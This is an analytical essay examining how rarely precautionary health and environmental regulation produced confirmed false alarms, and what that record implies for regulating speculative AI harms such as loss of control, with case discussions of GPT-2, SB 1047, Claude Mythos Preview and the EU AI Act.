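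The 12.5% figure is probably too low as an estimate of how the open cases will turn out, because scientists can usually show harm more easily than safety. It may still look like the fairest figure, since it leaves out the cases that nobody could judge. If confirming a false alarm takes as much research as saccharin and food irradiation received, many banned products will never qualify, because companies have little reason to keep studying something they cannot sell.

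The 67% threshold can also make the count too low, because a suspected risk that is 60% likely to be absent still counts as open. If the 32 open cases were on average 50% likely to be harmless, about 16 of them would be harmless. If they all stood just below the threshold, about 21 would be. Adding the four that the researchers could identify with confidence gives 20 to 25 absent risks among the 88.

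### What would happen if the open cases closed?

Not all of those absent risks would be regulatory false positives, because regulators must also have acted on them. Mobile phones, probably the best-known open case, might well fail this condition. The expert bodies that Hansen and Tickner cite advised a "precautionary approach" and further research, neither of which counts as a measure under Hansen and Tickner's definition. If research showed that phones were harmless, and no regulator had imposed a restriction or a label, they would be an unregulated alarm like the MMR vaccine, and the count would stay at four. The 41% in the table assumes that regulators acted in all 32 cases, so it is an extreme upper limit.

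Chemicals in plastics are more likely to change the result. The open cases include DEHP, one of the plastic softeners called phthalates, and a scare over bisphenol A in baby bottles. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that some scientists already thought precautionary rules on phthalates in children's products, and on bisphenol A in items that touch food, might be over-regulation. Good evidence that these uses were safe would turn both cases into confirmed false alarms.

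Genetically modified organisms are also on the list as an open case, and European governments restricted them. In *More or less precaution?*, a later chapter of the same 2013 European Environment Agency volume, David Gee includes those restrictions among five precautionary actions that he thinks illustrate the principle's value in minimising harm. Restricting the crops before the evidence was in may have been reasonable, but if the evidence is still open, it is too early to count the restrictions as a success. If research cleared these organisms and both plastics chemicals, the count would rise to seven false alarms in 88, or 8%.

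### Are missed harms more common?

To check Hansen and Tickner's claim that false alarms are rarer than missed harms, one would have to compare two rates:

- **False alarm rate** = measures taken against absent risks / all absent risks that somebody suspected
- **Miss rate** = real risks that authorities ignored or acted on late / all real risks that somebody warned about

The list of 88 contains some of the cases that belong in the numerator of the first fraction, and the agency's two volumes contain some that belong in the numerator of the second, but nobody has counted either denominator. The agency's editors were looking for late lessons from early warnings, as their title indicates, and unsurprisingly found many. The European Environment Agency describes most of the cases in the two volumes as false negatives, and Gee counts only five precautionary actions among 34 case studies. These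 cases show that serious harms are missed, and asbestos alone shows how bad such harms can be, but they do not show how often warnings go unheeded.

False alarms can also be harder to see than missed harms. Asbestos left victims whom doctors could count. A product that regulators never approved leaves no record of how safe it would have been, and if a company abandons an idea because approval looks too expensive, critics may never hear of it. The false alarm over irradiation was easier to notice because the FDA had approved irradiated bacon before reversing its decision. Some missed harms are hidden too. A chemical that slightly raises the rate of a common cancer may never come under suspicion, for example, and nobody knows whether hidden harms like this outnumber the hidden false alarms.

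The philosopher Daniel Steel makes a broader version of the historical argument in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He finds many long and costly delays in dealing with environmental problems, and few rushes into unnecessary and seriously harmful regulation. Boyer (2019), in *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, is largely persuaded by the book but thinks Steel applies this evidence too broadly. In Boyer's view, the evidence supports government action against catastrophes to health or the environment when there is a plausible mechanism for the harm. Steel also applies precaution to lesser harms, pre-emptive war and riding a motorcycle without a helmet, and the environmental record doesn't show how often precaution is mistaken in those cases.

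### Choosing cases without knowing the answer

A better study would choose its cases before anyone knew how they would turn out. Allan Mazur's *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004) comes closer because it evaluates fears about technology's health risks from a fixed period, 1948 to 1971, so true warnings can enter the sample on the same terms as false ones. Hansen and Tickner cite the book for seven entries on their list. They classify two as real risks, two as unregulated alarms, and one each as an open case, a trade-off and too narrow a definition of risk. None is a confirmed false alarm, but seven cases are too few to estimate a rate, and Hansen and Tickner selected them because they looked like over-regulation.

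For *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), Jonathan Wiener and his colleagues compiled a list of 2,878 risks, drew 100 at random, and compared how strictly the United States and Europe had regulated them from 1970 to 2004. Fabry and Garbasso (2014) explain that the quantitative analysis was meant to guard against selection bias, since earlier arguments about which side was more cautious had relied on a few famous cases. Wiener (2014) reports no significant difference overall, and only a very slight shift towards more precaution in Europe after 1990.

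The project measured how strict the rules were, not whether the risks were real, so it does not provide a rate of false alarms. But it does show that a government's formal commitment to the precautionary principle is a poor guide to how cautious it is. As Fabry and Garbasso point out, the United States has never formally endorsed the principle but often takes precautions, while the European Union has it in a treaty and does not always follow it. The four confirmed false alarms are evidence about what happens when regulators act on a suspicion, but because all four involved American agencies, they cannot show what difference adopting the principle makes.

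Researchers could use the same method to estimate the actual false alarm rate by drawing 100 precautionary measures at random and applying Hansen's definition to each. If five turned out to be false alarms, the true share would probably be between 2% and 11%. Open cases would add more uncertainty than the sample size. If they made up a third of the sample, as they do of the 88, the share could be anywhere from 5% to nearly 40%.

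### Would stronger precaution raise more false alarms?

Hansen and Tickner attribute the low count partly to regulators' existing efforts to avoid false alarms, and they want regulators to worry more about missed harms. But if regulators followed that advice and acted on weaker evidence, the old count would no longer be a good guide to the number of false alarms.

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 suspected risks are real. The table compares regulators who wait for strong evidence with those who act on weaker evidence.

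| | Strong evidence required | Weaker evidence accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Real risks acted on, out of 100 | 50 | 80 |
| False alarms, out of 900 absent risks | 9 | 180 |
| False alarms as a share of all measures | 15% | 69% |

The second group catches 30 more real risks and raises 171 more false alarms, or about six per extra risk caught. By the rule from signal detection theory, the change is worthwhile if missing a real harm is more than about six times as bad as raising a false alarm. Either way, the increase in false alarms could not have been predicted from their low number under the old policy.

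The philosopher Neil Manson, who reviewed Steel's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, worries that Steel's proposals would apply precaution at several stages. Scientists would let the aim of protecting health influence how they judge the evidence on a technology. Regulators would then apply a precautionary rule to the scientists' report, under a general government policy that also favours precaution. Manson thinks this would count the same possible harm two or three times. Each step might look reasonable by itself, but together they could lower the threshold for action much further than anyone intended.

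## What does this record say about AI harms that have not happened?

Nobody writing about AI policy appears to have cited the count of four in 88, though The Nature Institute, an American research organisation, quotes it in a discussion of genetically modified crops. The closest reference in the AI literature is in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025), which lists a book edition of the European Environment Agency's first volume, but that volume came out before the count. *The Historical Parallels*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, calls for a study of many past cases to weigh over-regulation against under-regulation. Hansen and his colleagues had already attempted roughly half of such a study for health and the environment.

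The general argument about false alarms appears in the AI debate. *Regulating AI*, an interview with the researcher Bronwyn Howell from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, raises the worry that regulators will block things that were "never going to be harmful in the first place". The argument is mostly about speculative AI harms, such as humans losing control of AI, which people expect from present or future systems but nobody has yet observed.

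### Speculative fears and forgone benefits

Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin argue against precaution in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. They write that "speculative concerns should not hold back concrete benefits", and that governments should wait for specific problems and then write targeted rules. They list 11 policies they consider misguided, including bans on facial recognition and delivery robots, a federal board to license important algorithms, and a right to human review of automated decisions.

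Most of these policies respond to fears about jobs, privacy or bias in systems that already existed. ITIF discusses loss of control in only a few lines, where it mainly quotes two AI specialists who thought it close to impossible. Its examples of useful AI at the time included software that wrote reports of Little League baseball games, so the specialists' assurances are a weak guide to much more capable systems.

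In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022), policy analyst Adam Thierer puts more weight on learning. He argues that engineers find out how a technology fails by using it, so a rule that forbids experiments also stops them from learning. In his view, precaution can therefore regulate "hypothetical problems that never develop" and miss harms that nobody foresaw. He thinks its main drawback is that it prevents innovation.

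ITIF and Thierer both make an exception for catastrophe. ITIF accepts precaution for nuclear power, and Thierer accepts it for harms that are highly probable, irreversible or catastrophic, among other conditions. He thinks autonomous weapons already qualify, while ITIF lists a ban on them among 11 policies it considers bad. So these critics and the supporters of precaution disagree more about whether the risks of advanced AI are like those of nuclear power or those of delivery robots than about the principle itself.

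### Is AI another old panic?

ITIF also argues that people have feared new technologies before and been wrong. Hansen's definition makes it possible to check its examples:

- **Cars.** Campaigners wanted towns to ban them because of dust, the cost of roads and the loss of quiet Sundays. AEI adds the early rules that sent a man with a flag ahead of each vehicle. The flag may have been a poor precaution, but cars were dangerous, and road traffic now kills more than a million people a year.
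- **The Walkman.** In 1982 a New Jersey town banned pedestrians from wearing one while crossing the street. Officials did act, but nobody has shown that headphones in traffic are harmless.
- **Passport chips.** Campaigners warned in 2005 that radio chips would turn American passports into "terrorist beacons". The government introduced them anyway, so this was an unregulated alarm.
- **Transistors.** In the 1960s an American politician proposed licensing all bugging equipment, out of fear that transistors would spread surveillance. The proposal never became law.

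None of the four examples is a regulatory false positive. ITIF's better example is genetically modified organisms. It says scientists agree almost unanimously that they are safe, and cites research suggesting that they could have saved thousands of lives in African countries that delayed approval. Hansen and Tickner left this case open. If ITIF is right about both the safety and the deaths, this false alarm did far more harm than any of the four that Hansen and Tickner confirmed.

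Other sceptics compare AI with trains, electricity, the Large Hadron Collider and the millennium bug. Victorian doctors speculated that jolting trains drove passengers mad, but there is little sign that anyone credible expected railways to end the world. New Yorkers who wanted electric wires buried in 1889 had seen them kill people. In 2008 a man sued to stop the collider, claiming that it would create a black hole and swallow the Earth. Physicists agreed that he was wrong, whereas many of the people warning about AI are leading researchers in the field. Nuclear power is a closer parallel because regulation may have cost a great deal, but the credible fears about reactors were of accidents rather than extinction.

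These comparisons rest on informal searches through a few famous cases, so a proper survey might find an expert doomsday fear that the searches missed. Expert concern isn't proof either, since experts in 1976 wrongly expected swine flu to return. The history does show that "people always say this" is false of extinction warnings, but judging whether the warning about AI is correct requires other evidence.

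### Choosing the best worst case

The law professor Matthew Tokson argues for acting before anyone can measure the risk. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, think that estimates of extinction risk are too speculative to justify restrictions. Tokson (2024) replies in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that governments already regulate climate change and pandemics without exact probabilities. He also cites a survey in which, by his account, most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something comparable at 10% or more. Narayanan and Kapoor later argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that people can keep control of AI without drastic policy interventions.

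For technologies that carry a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, he recommends "maximin", which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. If the worst outcome of leaving AI unregulated is extinction and the worst outcome of regulating it is slower growth, maximin favors regulation.

This works only if regulation removes the catastrophe altogether. A rule that cuts the chance of extinction from 10% to 5% would be very valuable, but having the rule and not having it are equal under strict maximin, because extinction is the worst outcome either way. Tokson supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models, as "a small step in the right direction". To justify a small step, he needs to take into account how much it lowers the probability. For example, a rule that cuts the risk by a tenth of a percentage point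 is worth having if the harm from the catastrophe would be more than 1,000 times the cost of the rule.

The worst outcomes of delay are also bad. People could die of diseases that AI would have helped to cure, or a less careful country could build the dangerous system first. Tokson concedes that regulation might be unjustified if the benefits it impedes probably outweigh the harms. If very small probabilities count, someone can demand almost any sacrifice by describing a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this "Pascal's mugging", and Broughel's *Rules for Robots* warns AI regulators to avoid it. The label doesn't fit a 10% chance of disaster, though it might fit a one-in-a-billion chance.

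Supporters of precaution often cite the ozone layer. In that case, the early research is a better parallel to speculative AI harms than the Montreal Protocol of 1987, because scientists predicted the damage before anyone detected it, as *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out. *Governing the Unprecedented*, another LessWrong essay, presents the protocol as proof that early precaution can avert the worst even under deep uncertainty, but by its own account governments moved quickly once scientists had accepted the evidence of ozone depletion. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* mainly recommends rules that produce information about AI risks, which would do much less harm than a ban if the alarm proved false.

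### Which AI alarms could count?

Two of the best-known AI alarms fail the first part of Hansen's definition, because companies and not regulators acted on them.

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that generated text, because it feared people would use the model for misinformation and other abuse. It released larger versions in stages and the full one that November. Critics still cite the episode as a false alarm. But no government restricted GPT-2, and OpenAI's stated worry was misuse, not a global catastrophe.

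In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their software. Anthropic cited a leap in the model's ability to hack. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The alarm therefore had some basis. In June Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards, ending the restriction on this class after about two months.

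SB 1047 also fails the first part, because California's governor vetoed it in 2024. The Internet Governance Project's *A Review of the Draft Report of the California Working Group* (2025) places the bill among the "more panicky approaches" of the period. Even if that is fair, the bill cannot be a regulatory false alarm because it never became law.

The European Union and California now have binding rules. The EU's AI Act imposes transparency duties on every provider of general-purpose models, which people can use for many tasks. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *EU AI Act*, providers of the riskier and more compute-intensive models must also prevent harm to health, safety, security, human rights and society. Under the Act's timetable, these duties took effect in August 2025, and the power to fine providers followed a year later. California's SB 53, a narrower law than SB 1047,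 took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

| Alarm | Who acted? | Evidence on the risk | Category in Hansen's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | OpenAI | Little sign of serious misuse of GPT-2 itself | Unregulated alarm |
| SB 1047 (2024) | Nobody, after the veto | Unsettled | Unregulated alarm |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Anthropic | Real jump in exploiting flaws, unclear gain in finding them | Unregulated alarm |
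| EU duties on the riskiest models | European Union | Unsettled | "The jury is still out" |

It is too early to judge the European and Californian rules, and incident records may not help much. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that legislators wrote the Act's definition of a "serious incident" for AI systems built for a specific purpose, then relied on it for the underlying models without adapting it. The definition also covers only incidents that lead to harm. Few reports could mean that the rules worked or that there was never much danger. The same problem arose with the millennium bug, when programmers spent years fixing a real fault and an uneventful New Year then made the effort look unnecessary.

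### Why the evidence may never settle it

Saccharin is the same molecule it was in 1977, so research could eventually settle whether the original fear was right. AI developers, however, replace their models within months, and a reassuring test result applies only to the models tested.

In one of the best such tests, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices biology tasks in a real laboratory and randomly assigned some of them to work with AI models from mid-2025. The models made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of tasks. This is useful evidence against the fear that those models would turn beginners into capable biologists. But it doesn't show what later models would do, or how much AI would help an expert. The trial could also have missed a modest effect, so its result doesn't justify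 high confidence that there was none.

Warnings about future systems are even harder to refute. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, predicted AI smarter than humans within 5 to 20 years, so nobody can say he was wrong until 2043. But a few proposals were specific enough to test. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, proposed strict requirements for a class of models, starting at 10²³ computing operations in training, that it thought could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. Meta's Llama 2 had already passed that level without disaster. If a government had imposed those requirements, the lower end of the range would now be a fair candidate for a false alarm.

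Hansen and Tickner's method would put true and false fears about future AI in the same category, "the jury is still out". It would reclassify a true fear only after the harm occurred, and it might never reclassify a false one. If governments regulated AI heavily for 20 years against a danger that did not exist, the method might still count no confirmed false alarms.

### How AI differs from chemicals and food

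In most of the 88 cases, a government that guessed wrong could reverse its decision, but some AI decisions cannot be reversed. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone with a copy can run it locally in any country. Thierer's case for trial and error depends on people surviving their errors and being able to correct them, which is true of a delivery robot but not of a permanent loss of control. The reasoning about keeping options open therefore favours restricting the most dangerous releases while researchers learn more. European law may allow such restrictions. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the precautionary principle would help states to justify restricting AI products that could do irreversible damage. European courts have accepted restrictive measures when studies were inconclusive, provided that the measures were objective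 and non-discriminatory.

If AI capabilities advance within months, a regulator who waits for a clear harm may have no time to respond. But the reasons for a rule can disappear just as quickly. Thierer cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte in which 68% of American federal regulations had never been updated. That counts against Hansen and Tickner's hope that governments catch over-regulation quickly, and it suggests that AI rules should expire unless legislators renew them.

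The forgone benefits could also be much larger. ITIF quotes a forecast by the accounting firm PwC that AI could raise the world's economic output by 14% by 2030. Delaying that entire gain by a year would cost up to 14% of a year's output, while the swine flu programme cost around $225 million. No rule now in force would cause anything like that delay, and the forecast is also speculative, like the harms. Still, a count dominated by sweeteners, pesticides and food scares is a poor guide to the cost of wrongly holding back a technology with so many uses.

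Companies' motives may differ too. Tobacco executives met in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, an article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) claims that AI executives instead promote distant catastrophes to distract politicians from discrimination, deepfakes and other present harms. He notes that executives who called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 did not observe it themselves.

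If Kayser-Bril is right, Hansen and Tickner's suspicion that companies encourage complaints about over-regulation does not fully apply to AI, because the AI industry could itself be a source of false alarms. But his evidence is circumstantial, since he infers the motive from the timing and doesn't claim to have found a plan. OpenAI also opposed SB 1047, which is odd if it wants politicians to concentrate on catastrophe, unless it wants the attention without the regulation. Many people who warn about extinction have no AI company to protect, and a warning that serves a company's interests can still be true.

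### When small assumptions decide the policy

Kaivanto applies the signal detection rule to AI and finds that a lack of good evidence makes the policy very sensitive to assumptions. The importance of the rule's exact threshold for action depends on how well the evidence separates dangerous technologies from safe ones. Kaivanto measures this separation with *d′*, the number of standard deviations between the average test results for harmful and harmless technologies.

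The table applies his formula to two almost identical thresholds, one just below 1 and one just above, assuming bell-shaped distributions with equal spread.

| | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Good evidence (*d′* = 2)** | | |
| Real risks acted on | 85% | 83% |
| Absent risks acted on | 17% | 15% |
| **Very poor evidence (*d′* = 0.05)** | | |
| Real risks acted on | 98% | 3% |
| Absent risks acted on | 98% | 3% |

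Two regulators who disagree slightly about costs will make nearly the same decisions if the evidence is good, but if it is very poor, one will restrict almost everything and the other almost nothing. Neither will be able to tell which risks are real. Kaivanto expects the same split when people stop trusting the science, because each side then relies on its own view of the costs.

Disagreements about AI are much larger than the gap between 0.9 and 1.1. Tokson suggests estimating extinction risk by multiplying the chances that people build superhuman AI, that it has harmful goals, and that it then wipes out humanity. One person might put these at 50%, 40% and 50%, which gives 10%, while another might say 20%, 10% and 5%, which gives 0.1%. With no further evidence, the first should support a restriction if a missed catastrophe would be more than 9 times as bad as a false alarm, and the second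 only if it would be more than 999 times as bad.

For some uses of AI, a regulator can gather better evidence before deciding. Kaivanto recommends "regulatory sandboxes", in which a company tests a product on a small scale, for a limited time and under supervision. The trial limits the damage from a mistake and shows the regulator what the costs are. Britain's medicines regulator runs a sandbox for AI medical devices, where the patients, the possible errors and the alternatives are fairly clear.

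Kaivanto doubts that this can work for general-purpose models. A regulator would have to anticipate what careless users, criminals and people combining several AI tools might do, as well as every benefit that a restriction would prevent. That list is endless, so nobody can supply the costs that the rule requires. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) also finds traditional risk management unsuited to these models, and concludes that governments should regulate specific applications instead. That would suit a medical device or a hiring tool, but loss of control could come from the model itself, before anyone has built an application for a regulator to inspect.
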